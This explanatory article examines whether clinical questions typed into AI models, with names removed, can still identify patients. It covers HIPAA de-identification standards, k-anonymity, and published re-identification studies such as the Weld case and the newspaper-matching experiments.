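# Can De-identified Clinical Queries to AI Models Still Reveal Patients?

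## What a clinical query contains and what removing identifiers means

A clinical query is a question about someone's health that a doctor, nurse or patient types into an AI model. To get a useful answer, the writer usually describes a case, giving the patient's age, sex and diagnoses, and perhaps a drug list or test result. Writers usually leave out the patient's name, and some services tell them to. The company that runs the model may keep the text, study it, share it or train later models on it. Whether someone could identify the patient then depends on the remaining details.

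Privacy law's established answer to that problem is to remove the details that identify people and treat the rest as safe to use. Data are de-identified when someone has removed or altered identifiers to meet a stated standard. In the United States, the standard comes from the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. People may still be recognizable in data that meet this standard. The federal health department wrote it for records held by health care providers and insurers, well before doctors began describing their patients to chatbots.

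### What doctors type

The best usage figures concern OpenEvidence, a free app that answers US clinicians' medical questions with links to research articles. A study published in *JAMA*, a medical journal, in October 2026 covered 952,008 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians. They asked the app about 271 million questions from January 2024 to June 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *When the answer will be there* (2026). That is roughly 285 questions each. Over the same period, monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the study, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 51.9 percent of the questions related to clinical decisions, particularly treatment, and 13.9 percent concerned diagnosis.

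The company counted 30 million questions and consultations in May 2026, nearly twice as many as six months earlier, according to a New York Times article that ran in the Miami Herald as *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026). Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) give a matching rate of more than a million questions a day in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. Other services add to this volume. An American Medical Association survey found that more than 80 percent of physicians use AI professionally (*More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*).

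These counts do not show how many of the questions describe a particular patient. Feng and colleagues' public set of real OpenEvidence questions cannot be used to estimate the share, because they selected the questions so that half contained patient information. OpenEvidence lets physicians enter a patient's characteristics and symptoms and ask for possible explanations, but tells them to leave out anything personally identifying. A query that follows these instructions can still describe a case in full.

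*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,571 comparisons from a website where 357 verified clinicians put their own questions to two randomly chosen models and picked the better answer. About a third of the questions asked for general medical knowledge, such as "Will air trapping resolve on ct with prone imaging?", which describes no particular patient. Another third concerned treatment and guidelines, and these tended to be more specific. One clinician wanted a "Treatment strategy for HLH in a 35yo with negative extensive workup" (HLH is hemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis, a rare and dangerous overreaction of the immune system). About a fifth were diagnostic cases, including an otherwise healthy 50-year-old with a first seizure. The site asks users not to submit protected health information, and neither of these two patients is named, but both queries include an age and a notable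 medical event.

### How much of the case goes in

The amount of text a doctor hands over varies a great deal. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, interviewed 22 US physicians who had worked through mock cases with GPT-4, a model from OpenAI. They sorted what the physicians did into four styles:

- Copy-pasters put the entire case into the chatbot. Fifteen of the 22 did this at least once.
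- Selective copy-pasters (six) pasted the parts they thought relevant, such as the laboratory results.
- Summarizers (four) described the case in their own words.
- Searchers (seven) typed a short query of no more than one sentence, much as they would into a search engine.

The numbers add up to more than 22 because nine physicians tried more than one style. Siden and colleagues then applied the same four categories to chat logs from two randomized trials, covering 95 diagnostic cases and 158 patient-management cases. Pasting the whole case and searching were the two most common approaches in both.

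Physicians pasted mainly because it was easy. "It's definitely less effort to just copy-paste the whole thing in," one explained. Some started pasting only after they learned that a chatbot would accept so much text. Others believed that a fuller input would produce a fuller answer, and one noticed that the chatbot picked up on points that the physician's own summary had glossed over. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports that many participants in a separate trial, built around a chest pain case, also copied the case or the question straight into ChatGPT.

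The four styles differ greatly in privacy risk. A one-sentence search may contain nothing about a patient, while a summary contains what the doctor chose to mention. A pasted case contains whatever its writer included, even details the doctor pasting it never considered. The physicians in these trials worked on test cases, so they had no real patient to protect. In practice, doctors might trim more out of caution or paste more because the record is already open on the screen, and the trials can't show which. Encouragingly, no style was associated with higher scores, so on these cases the physicians who gave the chatbot less information did no measurably worse.

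Hospitals have only partial control over this because doctors can download OpenEvidence without asking anyone. By the time executives at Mount Sinai in New York met the company's leaders in 2025, a third of the health system's 9,000 doctors already used it regularly. MaineHealth, a hospital system in Maine, shows staff a warning before they reach the site. MaineHealth's *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence* explains that the system has no business associate agreement with the company. Under HIPAA, a business associate is an outside firm that handles patient data on a provider's behalf, and the agreement is the contract between them. MaineHealth tried to negotiate one but has not reached acceptable terms. OpenEvidence also offers an agreement to individual users, but MaineHealth says a doctor's personal agreement does not cover the hospital system's data.

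PHI in that warning stands for protected health information. In its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines it as information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person, or that someone could reasonably be expected to use to identify them. A lab report with a patient's name on it is PHI, but a statement that the members of a health plan are 45 years old on average is not. A doctor who deletes the name from a case and types in the rest may believe in good faith that no PHI has left the hospital, but whether that is true depends on what else counts as identifying information.

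### What patients type about themselves

Doctors usually write queries in clinical shorthand about a patient who normally has no say in what goes in, while patients write about themselves. About 32 percent of US adults have turned to AI chatbots for medical advice, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Should you ask ChatGPT for medical advice?* (2026). Mayo Clinic Platform's *Digital Health Frontier Column* cites a similar estimate, a third of adults, and adds that about 40 percent of that group have uploaded personal medical information to a chatbot. Together, those two figures imply that about one in eight US adults has done so. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that users in underserved rural communities send ChatGPT nearly 600,000 health messages a week.

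Much of what patients submit was written by their doctors. *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026) reports that patients use ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, to make sense of their medical records and look into symptoms. In *How to use artificial intelligence (AI) and large language models (LLMs)*, OpenNotes, a group that promotes patients' access to their clinicians' notes, suggests a prompt in which a person with a headache includes the last note from their primary care doctor. It advises readers to first remove identifying details such as their medical record number, Social Security number, phone number and home address.

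That is sensible advice, and it reflects an idea central to this subject, that privacy comes from deleting items on a list. PBS reported that about three-quarters of US adults told the health research organization KFF they were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of health information given to AI tools. A patient who follows the advice still sends the rest of the note, which may run to a page of dates, diagnoses, family history and remarks about work. The message also usually comes from the patient's own account, whereas a doctor's account carries the doctor's name.

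### Identifiers and the people who share them

Two invented queries help to make the terms of the field concrete.

In **Query A**, a doctor writes, "58-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and stage 3 kidney disease. Which drug should I add for his blood sugar?"

**Query B** comes from another doctor and concerns a woman in her early thirties with a condition that affects 1 person in 500,000. The doctor names the condition and asks which treatment to try first.

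Neither query contains a direct identifier, which is a detail that points to one person by itself, such as a name, phone number or record number. Both consist of quasi-identifiers, which are details that many people share, such as age, sex or postcode, but that can single someone out in combination. For example, being 58, male or diabetic does not identify anyone on its own, but fewer people are all three.

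That group is the anonymity set, meaning everyone who fits the details given. For Query A, it contains every 58-year-old man with both diseases in the area the reader has reason to consider. A random guess from a set of 20 has a 1 in 20 chance of being right, while a set of one identifies the patient with certainty. Adding a detail can shrink the set but never enlarge it. The reader's own knowledge can also shrink it. If a colleague knows that the doctor who wrote Query A practices in a single small town, the set contains only the men there who fit, even though the query mentions no place.

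Re-identification is working out which person a de-identified record or text is about. This is possible without a name if the record or text has enough detail to reduce the anonymity set to one person, or to so few that someone can pick out the right one using other information. Query B starts with a much smaller set than Query A because of one word, the name of the disease.

### The two HIPAA methods

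HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify protected health information. Most people who speak of "removing identifiers" mean Safe Harbor, which requires the data holder to remove 18 kinds of identifier for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The rule gives the 18 in a single lettered list, but they fall into natural groups.

| Group | What the holder must remove |
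|---|---|
| Names and contact details | Names; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses |
| Places | Geographic units smaller than a state, with an exception for part of the ZIP code |
| Dates | All parts of dates except the year, and ages over 89 |
| Personal and property numbers | Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or license numbers; vehicle identifiers; device identifiers |
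| Online traces | Web addresses; IP addresses |
| The body | Biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voice prints; full-face photographs |
| Anything else | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code |

Most of these are direct identifiers, but places and dates are quasi-identifiers, and the rule limits their detail according to how many people would share them. A holder may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area covered by all ZIP codes that start with those digits. Otherwise the holder must replace them with 000. For dates tied to the patient, such as birth, admission, discharge and death, the holder may keep only the year. Ages up to 89 can stay, but all older ages go into a single category of 90 or over, presumably because so few people reach them.

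Phrases that doctors routinely write, such as "admitted 3 March" and "93-year-old woman", fail Safe Harbor. A data set also fails if it keeps parts of identifiers, such as patients' initials or the last four digits of their Social Security numbers, according to JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance*, a legal summary of the HHS document.

Two parts of Safe Harbor go beyond the named items. One is the catch-all in the table's last row. The other is a condition that the holder have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify the patient, alone or in combination with other information. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives an example from the guidance, a patient whose record shows that he is the former president of a state university. The list does not mention occupation, but a hospital that released the record would know that readers could work out who he was.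 Because the condition covers only what the holder knows, it does not protect a patient whom a stranger could identify by means the hospital never considered.

A doctor applying Safe Harbor would delete nothing from Query A, because the age is under 90, there is no date or place, and both diseases are common. Query B is harder to judge. Its diagnosis is not on Safe Harbor's list of identifiers, and a condition that affects 1 person in 500,000 is not unique. The rule sets a population threshold for ZIP codes but none for diagnoses. Unless the doctor knows that the details would identify the patient, Query B can also pass unchanged.

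The other method, Expert Determination, relies on an expert's judgment instead of a list. A person with appropriate knowledge of statistical methods must find a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or in combination with other reasonably available information. The expert chooses and applies techniques to reduce the risk, assesses what risk remains and, if it is very small, documents the methods and results. HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small" and does not require the expert to hold a particular degree. It stresses that risk depends on the setting, so a finding for a data set in one environment may not hold in another. Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because computing power and the supply of outside data change.

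Expert Determination comes much closer to the idea of an anonymity set, since it involves assessing what a particular recipient could do with the data and any other information within reach. It suits a hospital preparing a file for a known research partner, but not a doctor at a bedside. Doctors don't hire a statistician before typing a question into a phone, and they can't say who will eventually read it. A company that holds millions of stored queries could commission such an analysis, but an individual doctor has only the list of identifiers, or a rough memory of it, to work from.

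Once data have been de-identified by either method, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts their use or disclosure. If a hospital later works out who a record is about, the record becomes protected again. The hospital may attach a code to each record so that it can re-identify the patient, provided that the code is not derived from information about the patient and the hospital does not disclose how it re-identifies records. HHS acknowledges in its guidance that both methods, even when properly applied, leave a very small but "not zero" risk of identification.

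### The claim, in four premises

The case for relying on de-identification in AI queries is rarely written out in full. It seems to need four premises and a conclusion:

1. People recognize patients only through the listed identifiers.
2. A person or a program can reliably remove those identifiers from text.
3. A cleaned query reveals no more in a log than it does alone.
4. Training takes patterns from records, not the records themselves.

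A rule that applies to data only while they contain identifiers, or while someone can link them to identifiers, therefore covers the risk to patients.

"Covers the risk" should mean what HHS means, that the remaining risk is very small. Recognizing one patient would not refute the claim, but evidence that recognition is easy, or common for some kinds of patient or query, would count heavily against it.

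Each premise has some merit. Names and record numbers are by far the quickest way to find a patient, so deleting them stops a casual reader, and that may be all the protection the man in Query A needs. The second premise matters most for copy-pasters and for patients who submit their doctors' notes, because a pasted note may hold a relative's name in the middle of a paragraph, while a one-sentence search has little to clean. The third concerns the query log, which stores the questions put to an AI service, the answers, and data such as the account and the time. Query A is anonymous on its own, but the premise holds only if it stays anonymous when combined with everything else the same account has sent. The fourth relies on the usual view of machine learning, that a model trained on a million cases of diabetes learns the general features of the disease and does not need to retain any one case.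 That view fits Query B less well, since the training data may include only a handful of patients with her disease.

The premises can also fail separately. Software that deleted names perfectly would make the second premise true but not the first, because the woman in Query B has no name in the text to delete.

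## How ordinary facts combine to single out a patient

People can recognize patients from facts that are not on the Safe Harbor list of identifiers. The best-known evidence dates from the 1990s, before the list took effect, when Latanya Sweeney, a graduate student at MIT, matched a nameless hospital record to the governor of Massachusetts.

### The governor's hospital record

The Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, held records on about 135,000 employees and their relatives. Each medical encounter came with nearly a hundred items of information. The commission believed the records were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, describes how she connected one patient in those records to William Weld, then governor. Her method was linkage, which means matching details in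 a record with another source that carries names. It took three steps:

1. She got a source with names. Weld lived in Cambridge, and for $20 she bought the city's voter list, which gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex.
2. She looked for details that both sources held. The insurance records had no names, but they did have ZIP code, birth date and sex.
3. She counted the voters who shared Weld's details. Six had his birth date, three of those were men, and only one of the three lived in his ZIP code.

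His birth date narrowed the anonymity set to six people, his sex to three, and his ZIP code to one. An insurance record matching all three details therefore appeared to be his, and it listed diagnoses, procedures and medications.

Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, thinks the case was unusually easy. He recounts in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012) that Weld collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and that local television showed the video repeatedly. Newspapers reported which hospital Weld went to, the tests he had, his discharge the next day and the diagnosis of influenza. Anyone with the insurance data could have looked for a hospital stay that matched the news reports, without buying a voter list. Someone looking for an ordinary resident of Cambridge wouldn't know whether that person was in the state's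 insurance data or had been hospitalized.

Barth-Jones also points out that the voter list was incomplete, with 54,805 names in a city of about 99,000 people. An unregistered man with Weld's birth date and ZIP code would not have appeared on it. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code. The chance that none of the others shared Weld's birthday is about 62 percent, or 66 percent if there were only 150 such men. Barth-Jones concludes that the voter list alone gave at best a two-in-three chance of a correct match.

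That figure is probably too low because it counts every man of Weld's age, even though the voter list showed that no other registered man in his ZIP code shared his birth date. Barth-Jones estimates that about 35 percent of the city's voting-age residents were not on the list. If the same was true of 50-year-old men in Weld's ZIP code, only about 60 of them were unregistered and could have shared his birth date, and the chance that none did was about 85 percent.

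Linking a record to a name gives certainty only when the list of names covers everyone who might fit. Barth-Jones calls the assumption that it does the "myth of the perfect population register." About 29 percent of voting-age Americans are not registered to vote. Attackers can't find them through a voter list, and a registered person who matches a record may not be the patient, because an unregistered person could share the same details. Age also affects whether a birth date singles someone out. Weld's ZIP code, near Harvard and MIT, had about a thousand 20-year-old men, and only about 6 percent of them would have had a birth date that none of the others shared.

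### How many people three facts single out

The governor was only one case, so Sweeney estimated how many Americans could be singled out in the same way. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), she concluded that sex, full birth date and five-digit ZIP code probably singled out 87 percent of them, or 216 million of the 248 million people in the 1990 census. The figure was 53 percent with the town instead of the ZIP code, and 18 percent with the county.

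The census does not publish birth dates, so she compared the number of people in each age group in each ZIP code with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. For ages 19 to 24, there are 4,380 combinations (2 sexes × 365 days × 6 years). She counted everyone in that group as probably unique if the ZIP code had 4,380 or fewer people of that age, and no one if it had more. The ZIP code of the state university at Stony Brook, New York, had 4,666 residents aged 19 to 24, so she counted none of them as unique.

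Sweeney's all-or-nothing rule is crude, and it tends to overstate uniqueness because birthdays are not spread evenly. If 4,380 people fell at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 37 percent would have a combination to themselves, but the rule would count all of them as unique.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used a formula that allows for shared birthdays. Take *n* people of the same sex and birth year in one place, and assume that births fall evenly across the year. The expected number with a birthday nobody else in the group has is then

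*n* × (364/365)^(*n* − 1)

For a group of 200, the formula gives about 116 people. Golle applied it to every ZIP code and county in the 2000 census. The results depend heavily on how precise the birth date is.

| What is known about birth, besides sex | Unique within a ZIP code | Unique within a county |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

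Using the 1990 census, as Sweeney had, Golle got 61 percent, compared with her 87 percent. He could not explain the gap because he lacked details of her method, though he suspected that the 1990 figures by ZIP code were too coarse. The all-or-nothing rule probably also explains part of it. Sweeney's basic finding still holds, since 61 percent is most of the population.

Giving a patient's age is much safer than giving a birth date. Golle found that the typical American under 50 shared a sex, ZIP code and year of birth with about 200 people, and that nine in ten shared them with at least 40. These groups get smaller quickly after 50, as the number of people of each age declines. Older people also tend to see doctors more, so the patients who appear most often in medical records are the least protected.

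Sweeney's Cambridge study helped shape Safe Harbor, and the health department cited it when drafting the Privacy Rule. Under the final version, Weld's record could show only his sex, his birth year and the first three digits of his ZIP code, 021. Barth-Jones counts about 7,300 men who fit that description. Safe Harbor's list of 18 identifiers therefore already covers the most dangerous combination of ordinary facts, but the facts it leaves in still need to be tested.

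### Groups that hide a name but reveal a diagnosis

Sweeney's proposed defense, k-anonymity, requires every combination of quasi-identifiers in a table to appear in at least *k* rows, so that no person's combination is unique. To achieve this, the data holder makes details less specific, for example by replacing a birth date with a year, until every combination appears often enough. In these six rows from one of Sweeney's examples, *k* is 2 and the asterisk replaces the last digit of the ZIP code.

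| Race | Born | Sex | ZIP code | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1965 | Male | 0214* | Short breath |
| Black | 1965 | Male | 0214* | Chest pain |
| Black | 1965 | Female | 0213* | Hypertension |
| Black | 1965 | Female | 0213* | Hypertension |
| White | 1967 | Male | 0213* | Chest pain |
| White | 1967 | Male | 0213* | Chest pain |

Suppose a neighbor knows that a particular Black man born in 1965 is in the table. Two rows fit him, so the neighbor can't tell whether he had chest pain or trouble breathing. Each of the two women also fits two rows, but both rows say hypertension, so anyone who knows that one of the women is in the table learns her diagnosis without working out which row is hers. This is attribute inference, working out a missing fact about a person from the facts that remain. A group of 50 matching women would have a *k* of 50, but if they all had hypertension, the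 table would still reveal each woman's diagnosis. To prevent this, the holder also has to make sure that each group contains a mix of diagnoses.

The method also depends on the data holder knowing which columns outsiders could match. Sweeney states this as an assumption and admits that a holder can't always know what each recipient knows. In the table, she treats race, birth year, sex and ZIP code as the quasi-identifiers and leaves the medical problem unchanged. But a friend who remembers that the first man was short of breath can pick out his row, because the problem column then works as a quasi-identifier too. Clinical queries consist mostly of the kind of information in that column.

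Blurring details can also make them less useful. Barth-Jones warns that k-anonymity can distort the statistical relationships that researchers want to study, often without their noticing. In a clinical question, the effect depends on which detail is blurred. A doctor could change "58-year-old" to "man in his fifties" and probably get the same answer, but changing "stage 3 kidney disease" to "a chronic illness" would make a question about drug choice pointless. The doctor also has only one case, with no table of patients in which to count matching rows.

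### Unique in a data set or unique in the population

A record is unique in a sample if no other record in the data set has the same details, and unique in the population if no other person in the population has them. A match is certain only if the record is unique in the population. A hospital's file may contain a single 58-year-old man with diabetes and kidney disease even though hundreds of such men live nearby.

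Data holders have often released only part of their data and argued that nobody can then be sure of a match. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) illustrates this argument with an invented insurer that publishes records on 1,000 people, 1 percent of its Californian customers. An employer finds exactly one record that matches an employee, John Doe, on sex, birth date, ZIP code and a breast cancer diagnosis he has talked about. The record also shows that a recent treatment failed. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of its 99,000 other customers, or to someone else in California.

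Rocher and colleagues set out to calculate how good that excuse is. If *p* is the chance that a randomly chosen person has a given combination of details, and the population has *n* people, then the chance that a person with those details is the only one is

(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

*p* is hard to find because a rare combination may appear only once in a small sample, or not at all. The model learns from the sample how common each value is and how strongly each pair of attributes is associated. From these, it estimates the frequency of combinations that don't appear in the sample. This way of joining separate distributions is called a copula.

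Researchers tested a model that estimates how likely a person's combination of ordinary facts is to be unique in a population. They used 210 populations built from census and survey data, where they could check its estimates. When trained on 1 percent of a population, the model estimated the share of unique people with an average error of about 4 percentage points. When it rated a person more than 95 percent likely to be unique, it was wrong about 1 time in 15.

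Rocher and colleagues then estimated a 58 percent chance that Weld was unique on sex, birth date and ZIP code, close to Barth-Jones's 62 percent, and a 77 percent chance that Sweeney had identified the right man. The second number is higher because a match can be correct even when the person is not unique. If one other man shared his details, picking one of the two at random would be right half the time. If the hospital data had also shown that Weld had five children, the chance of a correct match would have risen to 99.8 percent.

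Their most quoted result is that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any data set, however incomplete. They calculated this from census data for Massachusetts. It is strong evidence against the insurer's excuse, since a small sample gives little cover to someone described in that much detail.

The 15-fact result is weaker evidence about how often a real attacker would succeed, because the attacker must already know all 15 facts about the target and the data set must record them in the same way. Barth-Jones had argued earlier that real sources are full of errors, old addresses and missing people, each of which can spoil a match. The later paper *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* estimates the chance that someone who picks a record and tries to match it to a real person will succeed,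 rather than a proxy such as uniqueness. The Weld calculation also uses a full birth date and five-digit ZIP code, which Safe Harbor removes, so none of these percentages is a rate for Safe Harbor data.

### Attacks on data that met Safe Harbor

Benitez and Malin (2010), in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*, estimated that rate for every US state. They assumed an attacker had a complete list of the state's residents, with each person's name, sex, race and year of birth. Even then, only 0.01 to 0.25 percent of a state's population was at risk. The paper's abstract describes these people as unique, but its table gives figures of this size for a broader measure, the share of people an attacker could expect to match correctly by guessing within every group. Unique residents were rarer, making up 0.0003 percent of Ohio's population, or about 35 of 11 million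 people.

HIPAA also lets hospitals share a "limited data set", which keeps full dates and the patient's county, if the recipient signs an agreement on its use. The share at risk in those data was 10 to 60 percent. Neither kind of data contains names, so the difference in risk comes from how precisely each gives dates and places.

Benitez and Malin then replaced the perfect list with the voter list an attacker could actually get in each state. The risk fell in many states, and to zero in some, because some lists leave out the necessary details. The cost of one correct match on Safe Harbor data ranged from nothing in North Carolina, where the list was free, to $17,000 in West Virginia.

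For their estimate, they assumed that the data gave no location more specific than the state, but Safe Harbor allows the first three digits of most ZIP codes. Sweeney covered that case in testimony to a federal advisory committee in 2007. According to Barth-Jones, she reported that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code could identify 0.04 percent of people, or 4 in 10,000.

These are calculations, but the US government also arranged an actual attempt to re-identify patients. In 2011, the health department's office for health information technology assembled a team of statisticians, including Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky, to try this on data that met Safe Harbor. According to Barth-Jones, they started with about 15,000 admission records of Hispanic patients from one hospital system and simulated an intruder who had money to spend and used a commercial data source instead of a voter list.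 *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* describes that source as a marketing file of 30,000 records and reports that the team found 20 suspected matches. The hospital system checked them against the real names, and two were right.

Two patients in 15,000 is a rate of 0.013 percent. Even under the most cautious assumptions about what an intruder might know, the risk was below 0.22 percent. An intruder without the hospital's help would have had 20 names and no way to tell which two were correct. But the team could not find patients who were missing from the marketing file, so the low rate partly reflects that file's limited coverage. An insurer or a pharmacy chain would have a better file.

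El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, searched for every attack in which someone had actually re-identified people and found 14. On average, the attackers re-identified 26 percent of the records, and 34 percent in the attacks on health data. These averages come mostly from small studies, and the confidence interval for health data runs from 0 to 74 percent. Only two of the 14 attacks involved data that had been de-identified to an existing standard, and only one of those two used health data. That attack was the government test, with its success rate of two in 15,000 (0.00013), so the review does not add a second measurement of Safe Harbor.

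El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to judge de-identification either way. They also noted that published attacks may be unrepresentative, because researchers are less likely to publish failed attacks and malicious attackers won't publish successful ones. In El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015), *Correction*, they disclosed that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a company in this field, and that all of them did paid consulting on de-identification, including Malin, who worked on the state-by-state estimates. These interests are relevant, though a conclusion of "insufficient evidence" does little to promote the industry.

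The larger limitation is that these low rates come from attackers who used demographic facts. In the Health Data Management interview *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, Sweeney noted that any unique combination of facts, demographic or not, is enough to identify a patient if it appears in both the de-identified data and a source with names.

*Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* describes an attempt to identify participants in an environmental health study from details such as the characteristics of their homes. In one community, the researchers correctly named 8 of 32 participants from data that met Safe Harbor. That rate of 25 percent is nearly 2,000 times the rate in the government test. They then blurred birth years into ranges of 10 or 20 years, which goes beyond what the rule requires. They could still name one of the 32, and for four they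 could narrow the choice to fewer than five names. In two other communities, the same blurring left them with no correct matches. These numbers are very small, and the data describe houses in unusual detail.

A similar gap appears within a single data set. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* covers insurance claims of 113,000 patients, prepared for public release in the Heritage Health Prize contest. A simulated attacker with background knowledge about patients could correctly re-identify 0.84 percent of them, or about 950 people. Matching the same data to the California voter list was expected to re-identify 0.0005 percent, or less than one person. In these studies, the attacker's prior knowledge affects the re-identification rate more than anything else.

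### The numbers for Query A

Query A describes a 58-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and stage 3 kidney disease. A reader who knows he lives in a region of 2 million people could narrow the candidates to about 12,000 men his age. If 17 percent of them have type 2 diabetes, about 2,040 remain, and if 17 percent of those also have stage 3 kidney disease, about 350 remain.

The estimate uses illustrative rates and, for simplicity, treats diabetes and kidney disease as independent. Diabetes damages the kidneys, so the two diseases occur together more often than they would by chance. If 17 percent were the rate of kidney disease among all men of 58, the real group would be larger than 350.

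A random guess from 350 men has about a 0.3 percent chance of being right. Many health care and statistical agencies worry about groups of five or fewer, and this group is 70 times that size. The text of Query A alone therefore poses little risk of identifying the patient. A reader with only a voter list could not pick out these 350 men, because voter lists do not show who has diabetes.

The group shrinks quickly once the doctor adds details:

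- His day and month of birth would leave about a 38 percent chance that he was the only one.
- Two further facts, each true of 1 man in 20 and unrelated to the rest, would cut the group from 350 to about 18 and then to about one. A pasted case may contain dozens of such facts.
- A location that narrowed the region to 20,000 people would leave three or four men.

The first of these additions breaks Safe Harbor because it gives a date. The second does not, if it gives only ordinary clinical facts. The third does not always break it, because Safe Harbor makes an exception for three-digit ZIP codes whose areas have more than 20,000 people. Most of these areas have far more people than that, but the threshold counts everyone, and only a fraction of them share the patient's illnesses. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a program can sometimes infer a location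 from the rest of a note, so deleting it isn't always enough.

For some patients, a news report can supply the name, as it could have for Weld. To identify the man in Query A, a reader would need a source that links names to diagnoses, which his insurer, hospital and pharmacy all have. A daughter or close colleague who knows about his diabetes and kidney disease might recognize him without such records, but would learn from the query only that his doctor was considering another drug.

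## Rare conditions and publicly known medical events

About 350 men in a region of 2 million people fit the description in Query A. Query B describes a woman in her early thirties with a condition that affects 1 person in 500,000. The same region would have about four people with it, two of them women. About 7 percent of women are in their early thirties, so the expected number of women in the region who fit Query B is 2 × 0.07, or 0.14.

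With an expected number of 0.14, most regions of this size have nobody like her. Given that she exists, the chance that nobody else in the region fits her description is e^(−0.14), or about 87 percent. This assumes that the condition is equally common at every age and that patients are distributed at random. The second assumption fails for inherited diseases, because a sister of similar age may also have the condition.

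Query B does not mention a region, however. Among 340 million Americans there would be about 680 patients, of whom 340 would be women and about 24 would be women in their early thirties. A random guess among those 24 would be right about 4 percent of the time. *A real-world data challenge* reports that the European and Canadian drug regulators accept a re-identification risk of up to 0.09, or 1 in 11, for clinical trial reports intended for public release. Query B meets that standard if the reader knows nothing beyond the query except that the patient is American. It does not if the reader also knows the region, because even without her age and sex, a guess among the region's four patients has a 25 percent chance of being right.

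### Who could name her

Even if only one woman fits the description, identifying her still requires a source that gives names, as in the Weld case.

In its guidance, HHS generally treats clinical facts as lower risk than demographic ones, because few people have access to sources that link clinical facts to names. That is reasonable for blood pressure, but patients with rare diseases often disclose their diagnoses under their own names. Families raise money for treatment online, patients join forums, and local newspapers write about their cases. Doctors publish case reports, which usually omit the name but may give the hospital, the patient's age and the year. Friends, neighbors and colleagues may also know the diagnosis.

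### Matching hospital records to newspaper stories

The best evidence on publicly known events comes from studies that took names from newspapers. For *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney paid Washington State $50 for a file of virtually all hospital stays in the state in 2011, 648,384 in total. The file had no names or street addresses, but it gave each patient's ZIP code, age in years and months, sex, hospital, month of discharge and diagnoses.

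She then searched a newspaper archive for stories about people who had gone to the hospital that year. Most were about road accidents. The stories typically gave the person's name, age, home town, hospital and the date. After she excluded people treated in other states, 81 remained. She looked people up in an online public records service to get their birth dates and ZIP codes, and translated each incident into likely diagnosis codes. A program searched for hospital records that matched each story, dropping one or two details if it found none.

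Of the 81 people, 35 (43 percent) matched exactly one record, 21 matched two or more, and 25 matched none. Sweeney writes in the abstract that an independent third party verified all the matches, but the paper describes a smaller check. A news reporter chose 14 of the 35 people and reached eight by phone, and all eight matches were correct. This is good evidence that the method works, though eight out of eight would still happen about 6 percent of the time if only 70 percent of the matches were right.

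Few of these patients had a rare condition. The file contained 5,232 stays involving motor vehicle accidents, so a crash injury alone identified nobody. Newspaper stories supplied the name, date and hospital, and the matched record could then reveal much more than the story had. Ten of the 35 matched records included details such as venereal disease, drug dependency or alcohol use, although most of those ten were for road accidents.

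Sweeney also hired a temporary worker with no training in computing or medicine and gave her five cases that the program had failed to match even with all the details. She solved all five in two working days. She found one of them, a skydiver, through other online news stories that gave his age and showed that he lived in another state.

Washington's file was more detailed than Safe Harbor permits. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler, Sweeney and colleagues repeated the experiment with hospital data from Maine and Vermont. They then tried again after removing the quarter of admission and the codes for areas with fewer than 20,000 people.

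| Data | People in news stories | Matched to one record | Matched after redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2011 | 81 | 35 (43%) | Not tested |
| Maine, 2010 | 244 | 69 (28%) | 8 (3%) |
| Vermont, 2011 | 47 | 16 (34%) | 5 (11%) |

Redaction cut the matches by nearly 90 percent in Maine and about 70 percent in Vermont. Full Safe Harbor treatment would probably have cut them further, because the redacted Maine file still had codes for seven towns, which the rule does not allow, as well as codes for hospitals.

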